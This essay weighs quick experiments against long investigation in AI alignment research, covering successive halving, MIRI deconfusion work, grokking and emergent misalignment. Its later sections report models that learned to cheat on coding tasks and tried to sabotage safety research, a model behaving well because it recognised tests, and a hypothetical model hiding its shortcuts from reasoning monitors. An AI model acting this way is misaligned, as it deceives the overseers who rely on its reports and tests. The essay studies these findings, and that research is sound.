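The risk of dropping a good model early depends on which models are being compared. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained many kinds of model on growing amounts of data and found that about 14% of the learning curves didn't improve as smoothly and steadily as people usually assume. Successive halving nearly always chose the best or second-best model from a group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in a group whose curves often crossed.

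Early results can be reliable too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) trained 200 simple neural networks for one pass through the training data, then kept the best three and trained only those to the end. This took 500 passes instead of the 20,000 needed to train all 200 fully. Across 17 tasks, the method often lost little or no final performance, though the loss was clear on some. It worked because at least some of the best networks were already among the leaders after one pass.

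One way to avoid dropping slow starters too early is to predict which candidates will improve. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tried this with 256 candidates at a time in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, but found that cutting less severely was a better use of computing time. When they kept at least 32 finalists, ordinary successive halving retained the best candidate in all 100 trials. The predictions took extra computing time because the program had to learn from fully trained candidates. Researchers who trust their own sense of which slow-starting directions will improve have a similar problem, because they can only have learned it from directions that somebody pursued to the end.

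### How Hyperband hedges

With a fixed budget, a user of successive halving must choose between starting many candidates and judging them early, or starting few and judging them late. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) argues that people usually can't know in advance which is better. It makes sense to start many if quality shows quickly or most candidates are bad, but few if quality shows slowly or the candidates are so similar that only long training can separate them.

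Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times, making the first cut at a different point each time. In one example, a candidate trains for at most 81 passes through the data, and each cut keeps the best third. The table shows how many candidates train for each number of passes.

| Schedule | 1 pass | 3 passes | 9 passes | 27 passes | 81 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest first cut | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
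| Early | – | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | – | – | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Late | – | – | – | 6 | 2 |
| No cuts | – | – | – | – | 5 |

Hyperband works down the rows from the top, choosing new candidates at random for each row, and returns the best candidate from any of them. A slow starter that would lose in the top row can still win in the bottom row, where every candidate trains to the end. But the user does about five times as much work as someone who already knew the best row and ran only that.

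When Li and colleagues tested this example on a network that recognises handwritten digits, the schedule in the second row did best on average and Hyperband came close to it. But on two of three harder image tasks, repeating the schedule with the earliest cuts clearly beat everything else, including Hyperband. Li and colleagues therefore recommend hedging only when people don't know how soon quality shows, and cutting early every time when they know from experience that it shows early.

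A research group could copy this by judging most new ideas within days but committing several months to a few, whatever the early results. The comparison is inexact because research directions have no equivalent of the single error score that an engineer can use to compare all the candidates. A person also has to learn each new direction they take up, while a computer can train 81 candidates without losing track of any.

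The hardest case for any schedule is when good directions are rare and slow to show promise. *AIM* (2026), which describes a system that divides an experimental budget among research ideas, shows in a theoretical analysis that broad coverage becomes more valuable as competitive directions become rarer. But slow progress is a reason to spend longer on each direction, and one person can't do both. Suppose one direction in 50 is good and a researcher has three years. Giving six directions six months each gives an 11% chance that at least one is good. Trying 78 directions for two weeks each raises that chance to 79%, but if good directions show nothing in their first two weeks, the researcher will drop them along with the rest.

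## Why do some researchers advise staying with one problem?

The calculation that favors dropping a direction early holds only if the researcher can tell a good result from a bad one. Researchers who advise staying with one problem think nobody can yet do this for the hardest alignment problems, so a quick test would either measure the wrong thing or be impossible to design.

### When there is nothing to test yet

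In *The Plan*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues that engineers can improve something step by step only if they can recognise a step forward. Someone who keeps making gliders fly farther will never reach the moon, even though every longer flight looks like progress. Wentworth agrees that researchers can invent measures of alignment for today's models, but he doesn't expect higher scores on those measures to bring an aligned AGI meaningfully closer.

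He thinks people are "fundamentally confused" about alignment, meaning that they don't know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore or how to divide the problem into parts. People who launch satellites know these things about their own work and expect them to hold for the next satellite. One of his test questions is whether the bacterium E. coli is an agent, and whether it has some kind of goal. Someone who doesn't know how to answer that about a bacterium will struggle to say whether a trained neural network contains something with its own goals.

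Deconfusion is work meant to produce the right concepts and questions before there are hypotheses to test. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for alignment theory. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published under researcher Nate Soares's name, describes the aim as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

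Soares's example is infinity. If adding 8 to infinity still gives infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by this. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two infinite collections as having the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight new items go in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new items pair with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 pairs with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so adding eight items hasn't changed the size. Subtracting infinity doesn't work, because removing infinitely many items from an infinite list can leave nothing, eight items or infinitely many. No experiment could have helped in 1700, because mathematicians lacked a definition that students can now learn in an afternoon.

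People who hold this view still build things. Wentworth notes that failed attempts to make amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He wants to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that would reliably measure high-level concepts such as "tree" and present them in a standard form. By 2018 MIRI was writing software to test its intuitions and wanted to repeat those tests quickly. Such experiments are meant to improve the researchers' concepts, unlike Perez's, which are meant to find a method that works.

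One commenter on a later essay by Wentworth points out that people have made this kind of argument before and been wrong. Some specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so better scores weren't progress towards real understanding. The networks kept improving anyway. But a model that misunderstood a sentence usually gave a visibly wrong answer, which its makers could then work on. Wentworth worries about failures that stay hidden, and experience with visible errors is weaker evidence about those.

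### Selecting for easy problems

Wentworth's later essay, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), argues that most alignment researchers are streetlighting, meaning that they work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter. Wentworth explains this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a very hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy-related work. Bob chooses an easier problem and soon has small but tangible results. He continues, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is making progress on something, though not whether it matters.

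This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 people start, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems have enough results to continue, compared with 20% of those on hard ones. After two years, 32 people are still working on easy problems and two on hard ones, although nobody has asked which problems are more important. Perez's advice to leave a problem when stuck and look for easier work would produce the same pattern if many people followed it.

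Wentworth describes a third newcomer, Carol, who notices the central difficulty of a problem, can't see any way to start on it, and turns back to something easier within seconds. He thinks she comes up with excuses afterwards, perhaps saying that her simpler version is a useful step or that it will help with near-term AI. Arguing her out of one excuse doesn't help much, since she will find another.

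He admits that, even if his account is correct, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. He assumes they aren't and refers readers to other essays for the argument. His account therefore explains how a field could come to neglect its important problems, but it doesn't show that alignment has. One later reviewer replies that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can solve.

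Another commenter disputes the example itself. Bob's topic is debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. The known objections to debate concern worst cases, and nobody has proved that it can't work. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, which the commenter counts as progress. The commenter thinks researchers who drop debate because a theoretical objection looks fatal are also flinching and giving up too early.

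### Long stretches without results

A third argument is that new concepts take years to form and that those years look unproductive. A commenter on Wentworth's essay says that such work requires a willingness to remain confused, and cites Darwin and Einstein, who went years without publishable results on their main questions.

The dates are roughly right. Einstein recalled in his *Autobiographical Notes* that special relativity came after ten years of reflection on a puzzle he had met at sixteen. Darwin began his first notebook on how species change in July 1837, found the idea of natural selection in the autumn of 1838 and published it twenty years later. But both produced other work in the meantime. Einstein had a job at the Swiss patent office and published papers on other physics, while Darwin wrote books on geology and barnacles. This fits TsviBT's suggestion that newcomers take some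 other job, spend five hours a week on alignment from scratch and do more only if they start to make progress.

MIRI uses the different example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's understanding in what MIRI calls three lines. Maxwell's 1865 paper actually used twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside reduced them to roughly the modern set about twenty years later, so the process took even longer than MIRI suggests. However, Faraday experimented constantly, so his career is better evidence for committing to a problem for a long time than for working with slow feedback.

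All these examples come from people who succeeded, and another commenter notes that many others may have been just as obsessed with the wrong thing.

The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak offers a reason people leave a problem too soon even when they mean to stay. In *Cultivating depth and stillness in research* (2022), he quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who described mathematics as "staring hard enough with enough perseverance at the fog of muddle and confusion". Matuschak was used to steady progress from his time in the technology industry. When he didn't know how to proceed, he would read more papers or build a prototype, partly out of fear that he wasn't good enough. He spent weeks this way, when he seemed busy but made no progress.

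A quick prototype, which Perez would recommend, can therefore be a way of avoiding the problem if it can't answer the question the researcher is stuck on. But Matuschak does drop a project for now if he can't find a version of the problem that makes him curious.

### What such a researcher does all day

Matuschak works in one block from about seven or eight in the morning until one or two in the afternoon, with the internet off and five-minute breaks. He found this routine by running short experiments on himself. For 40 days he worked for a randomly chosen 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes between breaks and rated his concentration. Long intervals did no harm in the first two hours, but by the end of the block his focus was shallow in about half of them. He now starts with long intervals and shortens them as the morning goes on.

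TsviBT claims to have room for only about 0.7 serious inquiries at a time, which with extra effort is enough to investigate one question for months or years, but never two. Much of that time is spent inventing proposals and breaking them. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* explains this method, in which a "builder" proposes a plan and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. One person can play both parts. Demski took the method from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) report on how to make an AI tell people what it knows, which is the problem Alice failed to solve.

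In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera that a robber might tamper with. They want the AI to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there. A simplified cycle might go like this:

1. The builder proposes rewarding the AI whenever its answer matches what people conclude from the camera. The breaker replies that an AI that predicts people's conclusions would earn the same reward as one that reports the truth. If a robber puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the first AI will say that the diamond is safe.
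2. The builder adds a second camera and a scale under the diamond. The breaker replies that the AI can predict what people will conclude from all three, so a robber who fools all three still gets a false report.
3. The builder stages some thefts, so that the trainers know the truth when the cameras are wrong. The breaker replies that the AI may learn to report whatever the trainers believe. That matches the truth in every staged theft, but not in a real one that fools the trainers.
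4. Both look for what the failures have in common. Each reward depended on what people believed, so it couldn't separate honesty from telling people what they already believed. A plan of this kind needs some other reason for the AI to end up honest.

TsviBT would then have researchers attack the general claim in the last step, for example by arguing that honest reporting may be simpler to learn, so training would produce it anyway. TsviBT prefers complete plans for this exercise because someone working on one part of a plan can keep moving the difficulty into another. Demski adds that the game shows which words need deconfusing, such as "agent" and "values", because builders and breakers keep getting stuck on them.

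ARC once ran the game as a contest. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that people sent in 197 proposals in about two months, and 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC grouped the main proposals by the counterexamples to them and found that most explored approaches it had already considered.

However, breaking a plan on paper shows only that something could go wrong, not how likely that is. One commenter on Demski's essay fears that researchers who treat every possible danger as certain will abandon simple methods that would have worked and end up exploring strange, complicated ones. The commenter would rather ask which training conditions lead an AI to model the people rewarding it, and thinks experiments on present networks could narrow this down. Demski replies that the builder is free to make that argument. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also concedes that its failure cases may or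 may not arise in practice. Anyone who needs a guarantee should take a single counterexample very seriously, but someone deciding what to work on next needs a probability, and an experiment may be the quickest way to improve that estimate.

### A year at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes what happened when a small group tried deconfusion. Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Soares mentored them loosely, for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. They began with the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may at some point extend to new situations while its alignment doesn't. Later they tried to understand idealised forms of reasoning that choose actions for their consequences.

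Kwa describes Soares's method as finding conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then working through cases and trying to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. In one exercise, a driver called Asher passes a cliff without swerving. It seems that Asher could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe that was impossible. Kwa felt like this was a confusion about the word "could". He later said that settling on a definition too soon loses the intuitions that might have led to a better theory of decisions. But he never learned to find such conflicts himself.

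For most of the year, the team would examine an angle for a few days to months, then abandon it as intractable or not what they wanted. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output. He felt they learned very little from the directions they dropped, and thought they severely lacked feedback loops because they had too few concrete problems. He went part-time in March 2023 and afterwards looked for projects with better feedback.

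His colleagues were less negative. Jeremy Gillen learned more in those six months than in any other part of his life, though he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. In one example he gives, he designed a simple agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that it couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led them to a problem MIRI had already studied. They had found nothing new, but Gillen now understood why the earlier work was necessary. Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had begun around the end of June.

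The team's experience is not clear evidence against depth, because they changed direction often. For Steinhardt, a failed attempt is much more informative once the researcher knows why it failed, and Kwa's account suggests that the team frequently moved on without finding out. They were also inexperienced, and were reluctant to share ideas because they worried about helping others build dangerous AI. Barnett thinks they often lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising. Soares replied that he had been reluctant to give the project much attention from the start. Kwa says a weekly meeting would have been better, and that he would have left sooner if he had heard one outside researcher's criticisms earlier. Conceptual work can get quick feedback if someone competent is available to criticise it.

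The case does support the main objection to staying with one problem. For most of a year, several capable people couldn't tell whether they were making slow progress or pursuing an unproductive line of work, and they still disagreed afterwards.

### Is theory or data the bottleneck?

In the same dialogue, Kwa doubted that early deconfusion deserved many more resources, and suggested that even interpretability might need data more than new ideas. He argued that physicists would have found relativity easily if they could have seen the clocks on GPS satellites drift. He also repeated a story from the interpretability researcher David Bau about John von Neumann, who worked out from first principles that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but got no further. Crick, Franklin and Watson needed images of crystals to discover the structure of DNA.

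The main reply came from aysja, a commenter who had studied neuroscience. Aysja wrote that after a century of ever finer measurements, the field still barely understands the brain. When aysja wanted to know whether the whole cortex runs the same algorithm, a huge literature on its structure was almost no help, because nobody knew how structure relates to function. Theory usually tells people which facts to collect. Aysja also pointed out that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued in a 1944 book that the hereditary molecule must be stable but not repetitive, and that this argument guided the search for DNA. Crick did write to Schrödinger in 1953 that the book had influenced both him and Watson.

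Kwa tentatively conceded the point about relativity. Between 1892 and 1904, Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the equations that drifting clocks would have suggested, but physicists lacked the theory until Einstein's 1905 paper. Kwa also accepted that Watson and Crick had used theory to decide where to look. But he didn't think a lack of better concepts was holding back a cure for cancer, since biologists already know the disease's basic mechanisms and that they are varied.

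Kwa then proposed that deconfusion, experiments and data collection each have diminishing returns, and that these returns also change as a field matures. Early in physics and biology, theory was the bottleneck, so better concepts were worth a great deal. Now that both fields are fairly mature, experiment and engineering usually matter more. AI resembles a young field in that researchers are still confused about basic ideas such as agency, but it resembles a mature one in that machine learning is huge and has advanced mainly through engineering. Kwa thinks alignment needs theory even if building AGI doesn't. He isn't sure what to conclude, partly because nobody knows whether intelligence has a simple explanation or is as complicated as cancer.

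The disagreement is probably mainly due to uncertainty about whether a few principles explain agents of every kind. If such principles exist, years spent looking for them could be worth more than thousands of tests on current models, but if they don't, a researcher could spend a whole career on a search that can't succeed.

### What would count as progress

MIRI admitted in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge its deconfusion work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. It listed several past successes, including logical induction, a mathematical account of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved. MIRI called logical induction only a hint about how such reasoning works.

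Some signs of progress appear early. Demski expects objections to become more technical as a plan improves. A breaker who objects to one step of an argument probably couldn't find a simple reason why the whole plan fails. Another sign is that a vague worry becomes a problem small enough to work through on paper, as it did for Gillen. But a group could see both signs for years while refining a plan that nobody will ever use.

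The evidence is stronger if other people can use the new concept without its inventor's help, as they easily can with Cantor's definition. Hebbar found his own problem concrete enough to work on, but noted that a problem nobody has formalised may depend on an intuition that one person can't pass on to another. The strongest evidence is that the theory works in practice. Wentworth says that if it doesn't, "we're still confused". He expects only the first few applications to be very hard, as with transistors, where one working device made many others easier to design. His thermometer would provide this evidence if it found the same concepts in several kinds of network and correctly predicted the effects of changing them.

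A researcher may wait years for that, often with little to show an employer. Wentworth would change his strategy substantially only if AGI were about two years away. When asked about perseverance, TsviBT had no clear answer, but thought that most people who are getting nowhere can tell and give up fairly quickly. TsviBT's best guess for how to find out whether a newcomer can contribute is to fund one to four years of original investigation, which would be expensive for everyone involved.

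## What has longer investigation found that a first quick result missed?

Darwin, Einstein and Faraday worked long ago in other sciences, but AI research has recent cases in which a first look seemed to settle a question and longer investigation changed the answer. These cases come with dates and numbers, so it is easier to check how long the investigation took and what it involved.

### Networks that learned after they seemed to have failed

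Around 2020, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI wanted to know how many example sums a language model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorised the examples and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), they then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models could add.

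Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, showed that a small network can suddenly succeed on new examples long after it has learned its training examples perfectly. They called this grokking. Their networks filled in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2). One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of that half right.

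Anyone who checked after 10,000 training steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise, and repeating the check would have given the same result. Most of the team's own experiments stopped at 100,000 steps. For this one, the researchers raised the limit and left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, to show how late the network could move beyond memorising.

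The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, near the smallest training set that worked, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical time to success by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. Two researchers with slightly different datasets could easily have disagreed about whether the network could learn the task.

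This is weaker support for persistence than it first seems, because Burda and Edwards hadn't decided to wait and would normally have stopped. Waiting also didn't work for every task. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks didn't generalise within the limit even when they trained on 95% of the table, and nobody could tell from the flat score whether more time would have helped. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who wasn't involved, asked MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?" Staying with a research question for months also demands far more of a researcher than leaving a small network running on one graphics card while they do something else.

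### How the network adds

Power and colleagues had plotted the weights of a network trained on modular addition and seen the numbers arranged in a circle, but they didn't know how the network used the circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues later worked this out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind language models) that adds modulo 113.

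The network treats addition as rotation. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. The network finds this as follows:

1. It gives each number an angle. If 113 steps make a full circle, 70 is at about 223° and 60 at about 191°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle in a lookup table, so it needs only 113 values of each and no general method for calculating them.
2. It combines the two rotations by multiplying and adding the stored values, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result corresponds to 414°, which is the same direction as 54°. The circle takes care of the wrapping.
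3. For every possible answer from 0 to 112, it rotates back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. For 17 nothing is left, so the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

The answers 16 and 18 would be off by only about 3°, for a cosine of 0.998, which is too close to 1 for the network to choose reliably. The network therefore runs the calculation at five frequencies, where each step goes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far around the circle. If all five count equally, 16 and 18 average about −0.39, while 17 still scores 1. Other wrong answers score close to 1 at one frequency, but none does at all five.

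Nanda and colleagues then tried to disprove this explanation. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the simple formulas that the explanation predicts increased the network's error measure by only 3%.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining it. The longer investigation therefore took about three weeks, during which he could run short tests on a tiny model. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he says he sometimes tries to confirm a guess and sometimes tries to break one, but has been most productive when he plotted things and followed his curiosity without knowing where to start. His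 later advice to look for a confident prediction and attack it is hard to follow until this kind of exploration has produced something to predict.

### Why the change looked sudden

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network contained before its answers improved. They kept only the five frequencies in the output and tested the network on new sums, which showed how well the rotation method worked by itself. Then they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, which showed how much it still relied on memory. In their main experiment, training went through three phases.

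| Passes through the training data | Ordinary score on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | Low | It memorises the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The rotation method grows and gradually takes over from memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers |

In the middle phase, the memorised answers add so much noise on new sums that they drown out the rotation method. Weight decay favours small weights, and the rotation method needs less weight than about 3,800 memorised answers, so it gradually replaces them. Training made steady progress for 8,000 passes that did not show in the ordinary score.

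Researchers who persist without results may hope that the same is true of their own work. But the new measures wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to keep waiting, because Nanda and colleagues could build them only after they had understood a finished network. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

### What became of the explanation

Later papers narrowed the finding. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on tasks like those where it was first seen. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks much like Nanda's often learn a different method, called the Pizza, instead of his Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

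Careful follow-up can also go wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, extended the explanation to other operations, such as reordering five objects. A few months later, he told The Inside View that further research suggested the paper's algorithm might be completely wrong, though he hadn't yet read the rebuttal.

Multiplication took longer to understand. Researchers who examined networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found a jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the mathematical tool those researchers used. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one particular number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses exponents, a few clean frequencies appear again. Power and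 colleagues had pointed out this equivalence in 2022, but until someone applied it to the analysis, more experiments of the old kind would have kept producing jumbled frequencies.

The delay still has no agreed explanation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) says earlier work had not explained why grokking takes so long. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting a network's design to suit modular addition greatly shortens the delay or removes it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (August 2026) still found no unified explanation.

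Nanda is proud of the work but thinks people overrate it. In a review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), he says its main value was to prove that someone can reverse-engineer a trained network. The techniques hardly transfer to real language models, and grokking appears only when the settings are just right. When a commenter called the work some of the most significant in alignment in years, he replied that he wouldn't call it that. Three weeks of close attention explained one network very well, but that doesn't show the network was worth explaining for the sake of alignment.

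### A model trained on insecure code

The second case relates more directly to safety. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. A team that tested only the model's coding would have concluded that it had learned exactly what the examples taught.

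The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to learn only the narrow task. Owain Evans, who led the research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no earlier argument that predicted it. The team also ran a small survey asking people who hadn't been told the outcome to guess it, and they didn't expect it either.

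Several simple explanations were available. The team tested them by training other models in almost the same way.

| Simple explanation | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra training on code has this effect | The code had no security flaws | The broad misbehaviour disappeared |
| The training only wore down the model's refusals | The examples taught it to comply with harmful requests | It complied, but didn't become broadly misaligned |
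| Insecure code is harmful whatever the context | The user asked for insecure code, for example for a class | The broad misbehaviour mostly disappeared |
| Companies' later safety training causes the problem | The starting model hadn't had that training | It still became misaligned |

Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intention matters, because it is malicious to give flawed code to an unsuspecting user but not to supply it for a lesson. The model fine-tuned on insecure code also usually refused openly harmful requests, which is further evidence that it hadn't simply lost its safeguards.

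### Eighteen months of follow-up

The team first published the finding in February 2025, with most of these controls, and other groups soon began to extend it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with bad advice on several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. The OpenAI team also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into readable components, and found a "toxic persona" component that the training had strengthened.

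Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic tried a more realistic version. Its researchers used something close to their normal training for coding, but included tasks on which the model could cheat to get a high score. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed other bad behaviour, and it tried to sabotage safety research when they had it work on a real codebase.

Evans tentatively suggests that training on insecure code changes the assistant character a chatbot plays. On this explanation, a generally malicious character is more common in the model's earlier training data than one that is kind except when writing Python. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation, partly because networks can learn narrow habits. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find one that taught the task equally well with less broad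 misalignment, but found no strong example. They could, however, partly predict from a model's internal activity before the training which questions would later get worse answers.

The follow-up also found harmful answers from a few weaker models that had seemed unaffected by the insecure code in a quick test with the original questions. They appeared when Betley and colleagues asked the models to write their responses in a Python template, which resembled the training examples.

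In a more troubling example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless examples, which seems like a sensible remedy. DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, then looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportions. But when its instructions mentioned coding, it gave harmful answers again, and it did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. OpenAI's earlier work had suggested that the problem emerged only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. That threshold may reflect the questions the researchers asked more than the model itself.

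Most of this work was short tests. Once a model is trained, asking it a question takes seconds, and a control usually means changing one feature of the data and training again. In one of the more detailed experiments, researchers checked both the code and the answers every ten training steps, and found that the two didn't develop together closely enough for stopping training early to be a remedy. The first team published its result and data so others could take over, and no single researcher had to stay with the question for all that time. Someone following Perez's advice could have run any of these experiments, as long as they didn't move on after the first striking number.

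### Scores that improved for the wrong reason

Something surprising prompted the follow-up in both cases so far, but good results are less likely to prompt one. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, and a team in a hurry could reasonably have recorded a success.

But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and its good behaviour might have depended on that. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, describes how researchers found and suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The earlier rate of zero correctly measured the model's behaviour when it could tell it was being tested, but the researchers wanted to know how it would behave otherwise.

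The 8% isn't a direct measurement of that either. Interfering with a network may disrupt more than the intended activity, so the result is convincing only to the extent that equally strong suppression of unrelated activity has no such effect. And a model that can no longer detect one sign of a test may still detect others. The experiment does show that the zero couldn't be taken at face value. The longer investigation was an extra experiment with a different method, and it fitted into pre-release testing rather than taking years.

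Training could produce misleading good news too. Suppose a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of appearing to complete a task without properly doing it, and the penalty also covers what the model writes in its reasoning. Before training, the model takes shortcuts on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards, it still takes 100 but mentions only 30. Someone who monitors the model only by reading its reasoning would see a large improvement.

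The number of shortcuts the model takes without mentioning them has actually risen from 20 to 70. To discover this, the team has to check what the model does as well as what it writes. A team that trusted the quick result would keep a penalty that made the model harder to monitor.

### How often chance produces a discovery

Positive results are also worth checking again because some arise by chance. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it no more than 5% of the time. Suppose someone follows Perez's pace and runs 20 independent tests in a month, one new idea each working day, and none of the ideas work. The chance that all 20 tests correctly come out negative is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

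If the researcher reruns every positive test once on new data, a useless idea has only a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of passing both times. The chance of any false discovery in the month falls from 64% to about 5%. Since only one idea in 20 passes the first test on average, the reruns take about one extra day.

If two of the 20 ideas work and each test detects a working idea 80% of the time, the first round produces an average of 1.6 true discoveries and 0.9 false ones, so 36% of the apparent discoveries are false. Repeating the test reduces that share to about 3%. It also reduces the average number of working ideas found from 1.6 to 1.28, so even a sensible check makes the researcher give up on some working ideas too early.

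Nanda estimates from experience, not from a count, that at least half of all papers are basically useless. The arithmetic in this example makes his estimate easier to believe, since over a third of the first discoveries are false even though the researcher made no mistakes.

However, repeating an experiment protects only against chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would presumably have scored close to 0% again on the same tests, and a network stopped at 10,000 steps fails on new sums every time. To find these errors, researchers had to change the length of training, the format of the question or the model's internal activity. Choosing what to change takes more thought than repeating a test, because someone first has to imagine how a clean result could be misleading.

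### Which investigations people remember

These cases are well known because the longer investigation found something. They show that a quick result is sometimes wrong in ways that matter, but not how often this happens or whether a typical researcher would gain by staying longer on a problem. People seldom retell a second look that merely confirms the first, and researchers rarely write up long investigations that find nothing. Kwa's account of a year at MIRI is an unusual exception.

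The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 researchers each spend six months on a puzzling result, and five discover something important. All five publish, as do five of the 95 who found nothing. Someone who reads all ten accounts will think long investigations succeed half the time, when the true figure is 5%. To correct for this, a reader would need records of every investigation a group started, including the ones it dropped.

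## How long should an interpretability team explore before giving up?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda and seven colleagues explained that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, something Nanda had once done for a tiny network that adds. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making AGI go well, and judges its methods by whether they help. The post also gives the rules the team now uses to decide when to stop exploring a direction. It describes Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as well, which explores with much looser limits and which the DeepMind researchers consider unusually successful.

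### Two weeks to find something testable

The DeepMind team starts from a goal it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal, such as suppressing the same behaviour in one of them. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

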